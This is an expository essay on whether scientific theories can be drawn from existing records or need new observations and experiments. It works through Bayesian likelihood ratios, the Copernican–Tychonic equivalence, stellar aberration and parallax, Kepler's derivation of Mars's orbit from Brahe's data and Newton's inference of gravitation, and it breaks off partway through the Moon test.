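# Scientific theories drawn from existing data, and theories that needed new experiments

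## What it means to get a theory from existing data

Scientists sometimes develop a theory by working out what explains observations that have already been recorded. Johannes Kepler did this when he found the orbit of Mars from positions that another astronomer had measured. In other cases, the existing records aren't enough to settle the question, and scientists need a better telescope or a new experiment.

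The history raises the general question of how much a reasoner can learn from a fixed dataset, meaning a record it cannot add to. Answers range widely, up to the claim that a superintelligence could infer relativity from a falling apple. How much a reasoner can learn depends heavily on its background knowledge, meaning the theories, mathematics and facts it brings to the data. But background knowledge doesn't remove every limit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, a shopper spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. Anyone who knows this can rule out six oranges, but they would have to look in the bag to learn whether it holds one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples, because both fit everything they know.

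An astronomer who works through an old star catalogue is reading an existing record. An astronomer who points a telescope at the sky tonight is making a new observation and may learn something that is not in the catalogue, but does not affect the star. In an intervention, the experimenter changes something in the world to see what happens.

### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the rule of probability for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. One version of it, the odds form, suits the comparison of two theories. Write T1 and T2 for the theories and D for the data:

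P(T1 | D) / P(T2 | D) = [P(T1) / P(T2)] × [P(D | T1) / P(D | T2)]

The left side gives the odds on T1 against T2 once the data are in. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which reflect the reasoner's background knowledge and preferences, such as simplicity, before the data are taken into account. The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under T1 than under T2. If the prior odds on T1 are 1 to 4 and the data are 20 times more probable under T1, the final odds are 5 to 1 in favour of T1.

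When the items in a record are independent under each theory, their likelihood ratios multiply. Ten weak clues that each favour T1 by a factor of 2 together favour it by a factor of 1,024, so a long record of weak clues can be strong evidence. But if the two theories give every item the same probability, each ratio is 1 and the product is also 1, however long the record. Further analysis of such data can still help by producing a third theory, or by revealing a consequence of one theory that nobody had worked out, which shows that the ratio was not actually 1. But if two theories do assign the data equal probability, no analysis can make the data favour one of them, and only the prior odds can separate them.

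Underdetermination occurs when two or more rival theories fit all the available data. It may be temporary or permanent. An example of the permanent kind is that Newton's mechanics gives the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so no observation will ever decide between the two. Some philosophers hold that all evidence underdetermines every theory, though Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, calls this general thesis "little more than speculation based on an impoverished account of induction". Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, which seems to support the thesis, but this does not settle the dispute because scientists rarely treat all those curves as equally serious candidates.

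### Two systems with the same planets

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus published a system in which the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. In 1588 the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe published a different one, in which the Earth stands still, the Sun and Moon circle it, and the five other known planets circle the Sun.

A few lines of algebra show that the Copernican and Tychonic systems place the planets in the same directions. In Copernicus's system, with the Sun at the origin, let **e** be the position of the Earth and **p** the position of a planet at some moment. Relative to an observer on the Earth, the Sun is at −**e** and the planet is at **p** − **e**. In Tycho's system, the Earth is at the origin and the Sun is at −**e**. The planet is still at **p** relative to the Sun, so it is at **p** − **e** relative to the Earth. Directions and relative distances agree at every moment, so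 an astronomer who improves the orbits in one system can make the same improvement in the other. Graney (2011), in *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth*, a study of the debate as the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli presented it in 1651, describes the two systems as "observationally identical" for the Sun, Moon and planets. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1 for any table of planetary positions, however long.

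The two systems predict different directions for the stars. For Copernicus, a star at a fixed position **x** lies along **x** − **e**, so its direction should shift slightly over the year as the Earth moves, an effect called annual parallax. For Tycho, the direction is **x** all year. Tycho looked for the shift with instruments accurate to a minute or two of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree) and found none. Either the Earth was at rest, or the stars were more than about 3,500 times as far away as the Sun. Saturn, the outermost planet then known, was about 9 times as far away as the Sun. Tycho thought so much empty space was absurd, but Copernicans accepted it.

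Neither side was being unreasonable, because they brought different background knowledge to the missing parallax. The probability of seeing no parallax is 1 under Tycho's system. Under Copernicus's, it equals the probability that the stars are far enough away to make the parallax undetectable. Someone who put that probability at one in ten should have counted the observation as 10 to 1 in Tycho's favour, while someone who thought such distances quite likely should have given it almost no weight.

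In the self-published essay *The Tychonic System*, Vanin (2026) argues that Tycho's system was never a credible alternative, and notes that Galileo dismissed it as unfinished and left it out of his *Dialogue*. Vanin also finds an inconsistency in Tycho's figures: given the distance Tycho accepted for the Sun, Mars at its closest should have shown a measurable parallax of between 4.5 and 8 minutes of arc. These objections concern the system's plausibility and Tycho's reasons for adopting it, and don't affect the algebra. Newton's law of gravitation doesn't affect the algebra either. It later gave strong grounds for preferring a moving Earth by adding a theory of forces, about which planetary directions alone give no information.

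### What the stars added

James Bradley, Savilian Professor of Astronomy at Oxford, found the first of the two stellar effects while looking for the second. His account, *A Letter from the Reverend Mr. James Bradley*, reached the Royal Society in January 1729. In December 1725 he and Samuel Molyneux began watching the star γ Draconis at Kew with a telescope fixed near the vertical, hoping to confirm Robert Hooke's claim to have detected parallax. Within weeks the star had moved, but in the wrong direction for parallax. By March 1726 it was 20 seconds of arc further south (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). By June it was back where it had started, and by September it was 39 seconds north of its March position.

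Bradley first suspected the instrument, then a wobble of the Earth's axis. A wobble would have shifted a star on the opposite side of the pole by nearly the same amount, but that star moved only half as far. After a year's work with a second telescope of his own, he explained the shifts by the Earth's motion and the speed of light. If an observer carries a narrow tube sideways while a particle of light drops down it, the tube has to lean forward or the particle will hit its wall. A telescope on the moving Earth has to lean in the same way, by an angle that depends on the Earth's speed divided by the speed of light, and the direction of the lean turns through a full circle every year. This effect, called the aberration of starlight, depends on the Earth's velocity rather than its position, which is why the first star had moved the wrong way for parallax in December.

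The evidence was strong because one number had to fit every star. Bradley used each star's observed swing to calculate how far a star at the pole of the Earth's orbit would swing. The eight stars whose results he printed gave between 40 and 41 seconds of arc. Suppose that a rival theory, in which the Earth stands still, let each star have its own yearly motion, equally likely to be any size from 0 to 100 seconds (a range invented for this calculation). The chance that seven stars would then fall within a second of the eighth is about one in 800 billion.

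Bradley conceded that the "Anti-Copernicans" might still deny both that the Earth moves and that light takes time to travel. They could also have supposed that the whole sphere of stars swings round with the Sun each year, and adjusted the motion of light to match, which would have reproduced everything he saw. Both systems would then predict his observations equally well, bringing the likelihood ratio back to 1. But this change adds to Tycho's system a motion for which there was no other reason, and so lowers the system's prior odds.

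Parallax was too small for Bradley to detect, though he thought he would have noticed one second of arc in γ Draconis. Friedrich Bessel reported measuring the parallax of another star, 61 Cygni, in his *Letter, from Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel to Sir John Herschel* of 9 October 1838. According to *First Successful Attempts to Determine Stellar Parallaxes*, he had begun a new series of measurements after Wilhelm Struve published a preliminary value for Vega in 1837. Bessel's figure was 0.314 seconds of arc, and *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years* (2017) gives the Hipparcos satellite's value as 0.287.

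Closer study of Tycho's tables would not have revealed parallax. His instruments were accurate to about a minute of arc at best, which is some 190 times larger than the angle Bessel measured. Averaging reduces random error only with the square root of the number of measurements, so Tycho would have needed about 36,000 sightings of that one star, free of any shared error, to bring the random error down to the size of the angle itself.

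### Watching and intervening

Bradley and Bessel observed the sky without changing anything in it. That was enough to decide between Copernicus and Tycho, who disagreed about what a patient observer would see. Questions about cause and effect are often harder to settle by observation alone.

Suppose a survey of 100 children finds 40 who play violent video games for hours and are aggressive in the playground, 40 who do neither, 10 who only play and 10 who are only aggressive. The games may cause the aggression, with half of all children playing and 80 per cent of players becoming aggressive, against 20 per cent of the rest. Or aggression may draw children to the games, with half of all children being aggressive and 80 per cent of them taking up the games, against 20 per cent of the rest. Both theories give the same probability for each of the four groups, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and would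 still be 1 if the survey covered a million children. A third factor that causes both, such as neglect at home, can also produce these figures.

Suppose the researchers now toss a coin to decide which children play. Playing then no longer depends on whatever normally leads children to play. If games cause aggression, about 80 per cent of the children assigned to play will be aggressive. If aggression causes playing, or neglect causes both, the figure will be 50 per cent, the same as for everyone else. If 80 out of 100 assigned players turn out to be aggressive, the likelihood ratio is about 230 million to 1 in favour of games as the cause. A number near 50 would rule out games as the cause, but it wouldn't show which of the other two explanations is right. That would take a second intervention, this time on aggression (such as a course in anger control), to see whether playing falls too.

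With three or more variables, passive data can be enough to identify some causal arrangements by the pattern of correlations they produce. For example, two independent causes of one effect are uncorrelated in general but become correlated among the cases where the effect occurred, and a chain of causes does not produce that pattern. Stronger assumptions about how the causes work can distinguish further arrangements, but those assumptions are background knowledge, and the conclusion depends on their accuracy.

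### Accommodation and novel prediction

A theory made from a fixed dataset will fit that dataset, and philosophers have long disagreed about how much that fit supports the theory. Accommodation means fitting a theory to facts already known when it was made. A novel prediction is a consequence of a theory that was not known or used when the theory was made. A fact can be known without being used, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) distinguishes facts not yet known when the theory was made from facts that were merely not used to build it.

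The philosopher Patrick Maher devised a thought experiment that shows why prediction impresses people. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results and guesses the hundredth. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both have now made the same claim about all 100 tosses, yet almost anyone would trust the second person more about the last one. By the odds form, the 99 correct predictions are overwhelming evidence of a reliable method, because someone who was only guessing would have had a one in 2^99 chance of making them, or about one in 6 × 10^29. The first person's recital is no evidence of a method, because anyone can recite results after seeing them.

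John Maynard Keynes thought the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". In his view, people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some independent reason for it, and the support comes from that reason. Some accommodations are certainly trustworthy. The philosopher Colin Howson imagined drawing a large number of tickets from an urn of black and white ones, replacing each after it is drawn, and proposing that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share drawn. The hypothesis comes straight from the data and the data support it very well, because background knowledge had already reduced the problem to one unknown number. A good fit is much weaker evidence when the reasoner was free to try thousands of different forms of theory.

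A reasoner with a fixed dataset cannot collect new observations, but can build a theory on one part of the data and test it on another. Bradley's work did something similar. He devised his explanation after seeing γ Draconis move, so its fit to that star was an accommodation. But the explanation also implied that light takes 8 minutes and 12 seconds to travel from the Sun to the Earth. Ole Rømer had already used eclipses of Jupiter's moons to estimate this time at 11 minutes, and later astronomers had used them to estimate about 7. Those times correspond to displacements of roughly 27 and 17 seconds of arc for a star at the pole of the Earth's orbit, and Bradley's stars gave a little over 20. The eclipse figures could serve as a test because he had not needed them to construct the theory.

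### Five questions for each case

A story of discovery usually leaves out the facts that would show how much the existing record contributed. Five questions bring them back:

1. What did the record contain, and when?
2. What did the discoverer add to it, whether a calculation, an idea or a further measurement?
3. Who else had the same record?
4. Which rival theories also fitted it?
5. What later settled the matter?

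Dates need care because observations can exist for years before anyone knows what they show. Thomas Henderson observed α Centauri from the Cape of Good Hope in 1832 and 1833, before Bessel had begun his series on 61 Cygni. Henderson was slow to do the calculations, and according to MacTutor's *Parallax* he lost priority because of the delay. His paper reached the Royal Astronomical Society in January 1839, two months after Bessel's announcement. His value was more than 50% larger than the modern one, but *The First Stellar Parallaxes Revisited* (2020), a reanalysis of Bessel's, Struve's and Henderson's original measurements, finds that all three had detected a real parallax with reasonable statistical significance. Henderson therefore had the evidence for about five years before his paper reached the Society.

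The third question is a check on hindsight. If many competent people had the same data and only one of them found the theory, the data alone were not enough, and the answer to the second question has to explain why only that person found it.

The measurement that settles a question may come long after most people have made up their minds. *The History of Astrometry* (2012) credits Newton with removing the last doubt about the Earth's motion, and Bradley expected few astronomers of his day to dispute it. Astronomers welcomed Bessel's later measurement of stellar parallax chiefly because it gave the distance to a star.

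## Kepler's laws and Tycho Brahe's observations

Kepler's three laws describe how the planets move around the Sun:

1. Each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. (An ellipse is the curve on which the distances to two fixed points, the foci, always add up to the same total.)
2. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves fastest where it is closest to the Sun.
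3. The square of a planet's period, the time it takes to go round once, is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun.

Kepler worked out his first two laws for Mars between 1600 and 1605 and published them in *Astronomia nova* in 1609. He took nearly all his observations from Brahe, who had made them before the two men met.

### Brahe's record

Brahe worked without a telescope, mostly on the Danish island of Hven, with very large quadrants and sextants. Their size helped because a minute of arc takes up about 0.6 millimetres on an arc two metres in radius. *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years* gives an error of about half a minute for his nine standard stars. His more usual error of a minute was still some 20 times smaller than his predecessors' errors. Kepler allowed for errors of about 2 minutes in Brahe's planetary positions. Ptolemy, whose methods had dominated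 astronomy since the second century, had claimed an accuracy of no better than 10 minutes.

According to *Mars Before the Space Age* (2008), Brahe observed Mars between 1576 and 1597. His most useful observations came near oppositions, when the Earth passes between the Sun and Mars, about every 780 days. By the time Kepler arrived, Brahe's team had a table of Mars's oppositions going back to 1580, according to Boccaletti's *From the Epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's Ellipse* (2001).

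Mars was the planet whose orbit was most likely to be recognised as an ellipse. Its eccentricity, the Sun's distance from the centre of the orbit divided by half the orbit's long axis, is about 0.093. Mercury's is larger, but Mercury stays so close to the Sun that astronomers cannot see it over much of its orbit. Jupiter and Saturn take 12 and 29 years to orbit the Sun, so two decades of observations cover fewer than two orbits of Jupiter and less than one of Saturn. Existing theories also predicted Mars's position badly. In August 1593 the standard tables were wrong by almost 5 degrees, about ten times the apparent width of the Moon.

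### A circle that gave the right directions

Kepler joined Brahe near Prague in 1600 and succeeded him as imperial mathematician when Brahe died in 1601. *Astronomia nova* reads like a diary of the search, but the lecture notes *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), from Tufts University, point out that Kepler's manuscripts show a different path. The book's order is easier to follow than that of the manuscripts.

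Copernicus and Brahe had measured Mars's motion from the mean Sun, an empty point at the centre of the Earth's orbit. Kepler believed that a force from the Sun drives the planets. An empty point cannot exert a force, so he measured from the Sun itself. The change makes little difference to Mars's longitude (its position along the zodiac) at opposition, and Brahe saw no need for it. At other times it can shift the longitude by more than a degree. Earlier astronomers had also needed complicated extra motions to explain Mars's latitude, its angle above or below the plane of the Earth's orbit. Kepler found that the plane of Mars's orbit passes through the Sun and keeps a constant tilt of 1 degree 50 minutes, which made those extra motions unnecessary.

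Kepler then tried to fit a circular orbit to the observations of Mars. At opposition, Mars lies in the same direction from the Earth as from the Sun, so each opposition gives one direction of Mars from the Sun. Kepler put the Sun off-centre and added an equant, a point from which Mars would appear to move at a constant angular speed. Ptolemy had put the centre of the circle halfway between the Earth and the equant, but Kepler used the observations to determine where the centre lay between the Sun and the equant. He had four unknowns to find: the distances of the Sun and the equant from the centre, the direction of the line through all three, and the moment when Mars was farthest from the Sun.

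Kepler used four oppositions of Mars, in 1587, 1591, 1593 and 1595. No direct method existed, so he guessed the direction and the moment and calculated where Mars would have been at each opposition. If the four points did not lie on one circle, he adjusted the direction. If the centre of that circle did not lie on the line from the Sun to the equant, he adjusted the moment and began again. He told his readers that he had done this at least seventy times. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26*, on the blog Diagonal Argument, reports that the historian Owen Gingerich programmed the procedure and needed only nine trials. Gingerich concluded from the manuscripts that Kepler had probably solved the problem five times as he improved the data.

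The model fitted the other eight oppositions with an average error of about 50 seconds of arc and a largest error of 2 minutes 12 seconds, which was as accurate as the observations. But it gave the wrong distances. Mars's latitude looks larger when Mars is nearer, so Kepler could use latitudes to calculate its distance. From these he calculated that the Sun was between 0.080 and 0.099 of the circle's radius from the centre, but the model put it at 0.113. He called the model his "vicarious" (substitute) hypothesis and kept it only for calculating directions.

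When Kepler put the centre halfway between the Sun and the equant, as Ptolemy would have done, the distances came close to the right values, but the longitudes were wrong by up to 8 minutes. Kepler wrote that he could have stopped there if he had thought 8 minutes negligible, but he trusted Brahe's observations too much to ignore the error. In his view those 8 minutes led "the way to the reformation of all of astronomy".

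### The Earth's orbit and the area law

Kepler used Mars to survey the Earth's orbit, because an astronomer who is wrong about the Earth's position will misread every sighting of Mars. Mars returns to the same place every 687 days, when the Earth is about 43 degrees short of completing its second circuit. Two sightings 687 days apart therefore show Mars at one place from two positions of the Earth. Kepler drew triangles connecting Mars, the Earth and the equant of the Earth's orbit. He knew all the angles from the sightings, the dates and a theory of Mars's directions, so he could calculate the Earth's distances as fractions of one common length.

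In Brahe's system the Sun orbits the Earth, and he gave its orbit an eccentricity of 0.03584. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 25*, also on Diagonal Argument, works through one of Kepler's calculations, which gives 0.01834, about half of Brahe's value. Kepler's other calculations gave values between about 0.015 and 0.025, and he adopted 0.018. With the smaller value, the Earth has to speed up and slow down as other planets do, which the solar force he proposed required. The correction cut the largest errors for Mars from about 5 degrees to about half a degree. Many astronomers resisted it until Giovanni Cassini confirmed it in 1655 with solar observations in a church in Bologna.

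Kepler next proposed that a planet's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun. To find how long the planet took to cover a stretch of orbit, he had to add up its distances at every degree. To save labour, he replaced that sum with the area between that stretch of orbit and the Sun. He knew the two were not quite the same, but the shortcut agreed with Brahe's theory to within 34 seconds of arc for the Earth. The shortcut was the correct law. The area swept out per unit of time is half the distance multiplied by the part of the velocity at right angles to the line from the Sun. This area stays constant if that part of the velocity, instead of the whole speed, is inversely proportional to distance. Kepler made this clear only in later work.

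### From the circle to the ellipse

Kepler now had three distances of Mars from the Sun that he had calculated from observations. The website Kepler's Discovery, in *Mars' Orbit is Not a Circle*, compares them with the distances that a circular orbit would require, in units where the Earth's mean distance from the Sun is 100,000:

| Required by a circle | From observation | Difference |
|---|---|---|
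| 166,605 | 166,225 | 380 |
| 163,883 | 163,100 | 783 |
| 148,539 | 147,750 | 789 |

All three observed distances are too short for a circle. Kepler at first suspected a mistake in his own work and was slow to give up the circle. The distances suggested that the orbit came in at the sides by about 800 units, with an error he estimated at 100 to 200 units. The distances were accurate enough to rule out a circle, but many ovals still fit them.

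The area law helped Kepler narrow down the shape of Mars's orbit. With a circular orbit, the law put Mars about 8 arcminutes too far ahead when it was an eighth of the way round from its farthest point from the Sun, and about 8 arcminutes too far behind at three-eighths. Kepler then tried an egg-shaped orbit, for which he had devised a physical cause, and approximated it by an ellipse 858 parts in 100,000 narrower than the circle. This gave errors of almost the same size in the opposite direction. An orbit midway between the two, 429 parts in 100,000 narrower than the circle, would remove both sets of errors.

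He then noticed that 1.00429 was the secant of an angle he already had in his diagram, the largest angle between the lines from Mars to the Sun and to the centre of the circle. This suggested a rule for the distance at every point:

r = a(1 + e cos E)

Here *a* is the circle's radius, *e* is the eccentricity and *E* is an angle at the centre of the circle, measured from the point where Mars is farthest from the Sun. The rule gives Mars's distances from the Sun, but Kepler still had to decide in which direction to draw them. His first choice produced a curve with bulging sides, which he called "puffy-cheeked" and rejected. His second put Mars on a perpendicular from the circle to the long axis, which gives an exact ellipse.

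### How accurate the data had to be

Kepler gave the elliptical orbit of Mars an eccentricity of 0.0926, which makes its short axis √(1 − 0.0926²) = 0.9957 times its long axis. In a drawing 20 centimetres long, the orbit would be less than a millimetre narrower than it is long, but the Sun would be more than 9 millimetres from the centre. The off-centre Sun was therefore easy to detect, and Ptolemy had already allowed for the same effect in his system.

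The effect on Mars's direction shows how good the observations had to be. Let M be the angle through which Mars would have moved since its closest point to the Sun if its motion were uniform. To second order in *e*, its actual angle is:

θ = M + 2e sin M + c e² sin 2M

The value of c is 5/4 for an ellipse with the area law, 3/2 for a circle with the area law, and 1 for a circle with Ptolemy's halfway centre. Each circle is wrong by up to e²/4, or 7.4 minutes of arc, which explains the 8 minutes that Kepler kept finding. The formula also explains why the vicarious hypothesis worked so well. A circle with an equant has c = 5/4, like the ellipse, if its centre lies 0.625 of the way from the Sun to the equant, and Kepler's trials had put it at 0.61.

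Suppose an astronomer has measured Mars's direction from the Sun at twelve oppositions, with independent errors of 2 minutes. If the orbit is an ellipse, the likelihood ratio will typically favour it over either circle by more than 10^17 to 1. With errors of 10 minutes, the typical ratio falls to about 5 to 1. But Ptolemy's figure of 10 minutes applied to directions from the Earth. When these are converted to directions from the Sun, an error in Mars's place shrinks, because Mars at opposition is nearer to the Earth than to the Sun, but errors in the Sun's place add to it. *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* calls effects of this order "barely non observable" in the older data, which seems fair. For Jupiter and Saturn the difference is only 2 to 3 minutes, so it would have been hard to detect even in Brahe's observations.

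### The third law

Kepler found the third law in 1618 and published it in *Harmonice mundi* the following year. If a planet's period T is in years and its mean distance a from the Sun is in units of the Earth's mean distance, the law is T² = a³. Mars's mean distance is 1.52369, so its period should be √(1.52369³) = 1.8808 years, or 687 days, which is the observed value.

This law needed only a period and a mean distance for each planet, and Copernicus had published both in 1543. Kepler himself had searched the same figures for a rule in 1596 and found a wrong one. *Johannes Kepler* (2008), in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, prints the results. They appear here beside the values that the third law gives, as the inner planet's distance divided by the outer's:

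| Planets | Copernicus | 1596 rule | Third law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter/Saturn | 0.572 | 0.574 | 0.545 |
| Mars/Jupiter | 0.290 | 0.274 | 0.293 |
| Earth/Mars | 0.658 | 0.694 | 0.656 |
| Venus/Earth | 0.719 | 0.762 | 0.723 |
| Mercury/Venus | 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.535 |

The third law fits Copernicus's distances better in four cases out of five, so someone who thought of it in 1543 would have had reason to take it seriously. But it misses by 5 per cent for Saturn and 7 per cent for Mercury, because Copernicus's distances for those planets were wrong. Astronomers needed more accurate distances to show that the law was exact.

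### Whether Brahe's record was enough

Brahe had a theory of Mars that was accurate to 2 arcminutes in longitude at opposition, according to Boccaletti, but it failed for latitudes and away from opposition. His assistant Christian Longomontanus produced a model of Mars that used a small extra circle instead of an equant. Diagonal Argument notes that, in Kepler's terms, this model puts the centre 0.625 of the way from the Sun to the equant, which is the best place for longitudes. Both men had something close to Kepler's vicarious hypothesis, from the same observations, but neither found the ellipse. Few others had the chance, because Brahe guarded his data and his heirs claimed the rights to them after his death.

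Kepler went further because he wanted a single physical account of both directions and distances. His belief in a force from the Sun led him to measure from the Sun itself, to treat the Earth like any other planet and to look for a link between speed and distance. His physics was mostly wrong. He thought the force was magnetic, and his attempt to explain Mars's changing distance led him to the egg-shaped orbit. But these mistaken ideas still led him to the right calculations, and Tycho's observations, accurate to 2 arcminutes, exposed many of his errors.

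Sources disagree about how strongly the data pointed to an ellipse. Newton, who later derived the ellipse from a law of gravitation, wrote that Kepler knew the orbit was oval and "guest it to be elliptical". Gingerich told Scientific American that Kepler finding the ellipse by fitting a curve to Brahe's records is a myth. In his view, the records showed only that the orbit was not a circle. Intellectual Mathematics, a website on the history of mathematics, gives the data a larger role, arguing that Kepler found his laws of speed and distance "essentially empirically", with the help of intermediate models.

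The puffy-cheeked curve supports Gingerich's view. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography says that the curve fits Brahe's observations and that Kepler rejected it because of an error in his calculation. Under the area law, Mars's direction from the Sun differs between this curve and the ellipse by at most e³/3, or about 0.9 minutes of arc. Twelve oppositions with errors of 2 minutes would typically favour the ellipse by only about 1.5 to 1. Together with the area law, Brahe's data did determine how much narrower than a circle the orbit is. Kepler preferred the exact ellipse because of its simplicity and his physics.

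More accurate observations might have made Kepler's search harder. *Lambert's problem in orbital dynamics* (2025) points out that Brahe's observations were accurate enough to rule out a circle but too coarse to show the small disturbances caused by the other planets, which would have misled Kepler.

Kepler also added to Brahe's record by observing the oppositions of 1602 and 1604 himself, but they made little difference to the outcome. He had fitted the vicarious hypothesis to four of Brahe's oppositions, and he checked it against eight others, six of Brahe's and his own two.

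In 1988 William Donahue, who translated *Astronomia nova* into English, reported that Kepler had calculated a table of Mars's positions from the elliptical theory and presented it as the result of triangulation from observations. According to Kepler's Discovery, Donahue argued that triangulation was too imprecise to determine the orbit and that Kepler used it only as a guide. The table provides no independent support for the ellipse, since positions calculated from any theory will agree with that theory. It is also a reason to distrust Kepler's account of how he arrived at the ellipse.

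Brahe's sightings from the Earth were genuine, however. Tufts University gives the differences between the elliptical orbit and 28 of these sightings, made around seven oppositions between 1583 and 1595. The average difference is under 3 minutes of arc and the largest is under 6. According to a modern recalculation, three of the four worst cases are mainly due to bad observations. Donahue's finding therefore casts much more doubt on Kepler's presentation of the evidence than on the orbit.

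### The transit of Mercury in 1631

Kepler applied his laws to all the planets in the *Rudolphine Tables* of 1627. Two years later he published a notice telling astronomers that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun on 7 November 1631. *Written on Mercury's transit of 1631*, from the French institute IMCCE, describes the notice. The prediction was novel because no one had knowingly seen such a transit. Kepler thought he had seen one in 1607, but it was a sunspot. He died in 1630, before the transit.

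Pierre Gassendi watched for Mercury's transit from Paris, starting two days early because the timing was uncertain. He projected the Sun's image through a telescope onto a screen, where he had drawn a circle and divided its diameter into 60 parts of about 30 seconds of arc each (IMCCE, *A la mesure du ciel 5*, 2023). *Observing Transits of Mercury from 1631 to Now* (Timberlake, 2019) explains that astronomers expected Mercury to look about a tenth as wide as the Sun. Its apparent width was only about 1/200 of the Sun's, and Gassendi nearly missed Mercury because he took it for a sunspot until he saw how fast it was moving.

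Gassendi timed Mercury's departure from the Sun's disc at 10:28 in the morning, within a minute of the modern calculation in *P. Gassendi and the Mercury transit of 1631*, from the Observatoire de la Côte d'Azur. The transit came nearly five hours earlier than Kepler had predicted. Mercury moved across the Sun at about 6 minutes of arc an hour, so tables that were wrong by several degrees would have missed the transit by a day or more. The agreement with Kepler's prediction was strong evidence for his tables over the older ones, but it was not close enough to test the ellipse itself, because replacing Mercury's ellipse with a circle, while keeping the area law and everything else the same, would have shifted the transit by only two or three hours.

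According to *Credentialing Kepler* (Gingerich, 2005), the success drew attention to Kepler's tables, which were hard to use. Kepler had announced that after December 1631, Venus would not cross the Sun again until 1761, but his tables implied a transit in 1639. The English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks realised this in time and observed the transit.

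## Newton's law of gravitation and the motions of the planets

Under Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, any two bodies attract each other with a force that depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and on the distance r between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The constant G is the same for all bodies. Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to a quarter. Newton published the law in 1687 in the *Principia* (*The Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*). In its third book, he used the observed motions of the planets and moons to infer the force that produces them. He relied mostly on astronomical records, but he also needed a measurement of the Earth's size and experiments with pendulums.

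### What astronomers knew before Newton

Kepler's laws were not yet established when Newton began. *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, George Smith's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that Newton knew of seven methods for calculating planetary orbits, all about equally accurate. Kepler's method was sometimes wrong by a quarter of the Moon's width, or about 8 minutes of arc. All seven used an ellipse, largely because Kepler had predicted the transit of Mercury, but only Kepler and Jeremiah Horrocks used the area law. The others replaced it with geometrical constructions. Newton first learned orbital astronomy from a book by Thomas Streete, who used one of these constructions.

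Other people also had what they needed to derive an inverse-square force. In 1673 Christiaan Huygens published the mathematics of circular motion, in which the force needed to hold a body in orbit is proportional to r/T², where r is the radius and T is the period. By Kepler's third law T² is proportional to r³, so the force is proportional to 1/r². But this calculation covers only circular orbits. Robert Hooke in 1679 and Edmond Halley in 1684 asked Newton what path a body would follow under such a force if its distance from the centre varied. In November 1684 Newton sent Halley a nine-page tract with the answer. The path is an ellipse with the centre of force at one focus, unless the body moves fast enough to escape.

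### From the motions to the force

Newton began his argument with six "phenomena". In the third edition, of 1726, they are:

1. Jupiter's moons sweep out equal areas in equal times around Jupiter, and their periods and distances follow Kepler's third law.
2. Saturn's moons do the same around Saturn.
3. Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn circle the Sun.
4. These planets and the Earth follow the third law (or the Sun does, if it circles the Earth).
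5. The planets sweep out equal areas around the Sun, but not around the Earth.
6. The Moon sweeps out equal areas around the Earth.

The fourth phenomenon holds in Tycho Brahe's system as well as in Copernicus's. The first two come from observations made with telescopes, which Brahe did not have. James Pound, for example, measured the greatest apparent distances of Jupiter's third and fourth moons from the planet as 4 minutes 42 seconds of arc and 8 minutes 16 seconds, a ratio of 1.759. Kepler's third law gives the same ratio from their periods of 7.155 and 16.689 days.

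Newton inferred the direction of the force from the area law. Suppose a planet moves in a straight line from A to B in one second, with the Sun at S. If no force acts, it will travel an equal distance from B to C in the next second. The triangles SAB and SBC have equal areas, because their bases are equal and lie on one line. Now suppose the planet receives a push at B, directed exactly towards S, and ends the second at D instead of C. The push moves its end point parallel to the line SB, so the triangles SBC and SBD have the same base and height, and the area does not change. A push along a line that misses S would change the area. Equal areas therefore show that the force acts along the line to the Sun. As the intervals are made shorter, the separate pushes approach a continuous pull.

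Newton used Kepler's third law to work out how the force varies with distance. He proved that if the periods are proportional to rⁿ, the force is proportional to 1/r²ⁿ⁻¹. In Kepler's law n is 3/2, which gives an inverse square. *The Mathematical Principles* lists the planets' mean distances according to both Kepler and the French astronomer Ismaël Boulliau. Between Mercury and Saturn, Kepler's distances imply a force inversely proportional to the distance to the power 2.005, and Boulliau's imply a power of 1.997.

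The orbits themselves provide a more sensitive test. Under an exact inverse-square force, a planet's aphelion, its farthest point from the Sun, stays where it is. If the power were 2.01 instead of 2, Newton's formula for nearly circular orbits implies that the aphelion of Mars would move by about 1.8 degrees every orbit, or nearly 100 degrees a century, which astronomers would easily have noticed.

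Kepler's first law is not among Newton's six phenomena. A body can also move in an ellipse under a force directed toward the centre of the ellipse and proportional to the distance from it. In a nearly circular orbit, the centre and the focus are close together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an approximate ellipse of this kind does not imply even an approximately inverse-square force.

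### The Moon test

The Earth has only one Moon, so Newton could not use the third law to find how the Earth's pull changes with distance. He compared the Moon with falling bodies on the ground instead. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away and takes 27 days, 7 hours and 43 minutes to circle the Earth, which is 39,343 minutes.
2. The Earth's circumference is 123,249,600 Paris feet (a Paris foot is about 32.5 centimetres). The Moon's orbit is 60 times as long, so the Moon travels about 187,960 feet a minute.
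3. In one minute it falls away from a straight line by its speed squared divided by twice its distance from the Earth, or 15.01 feet.
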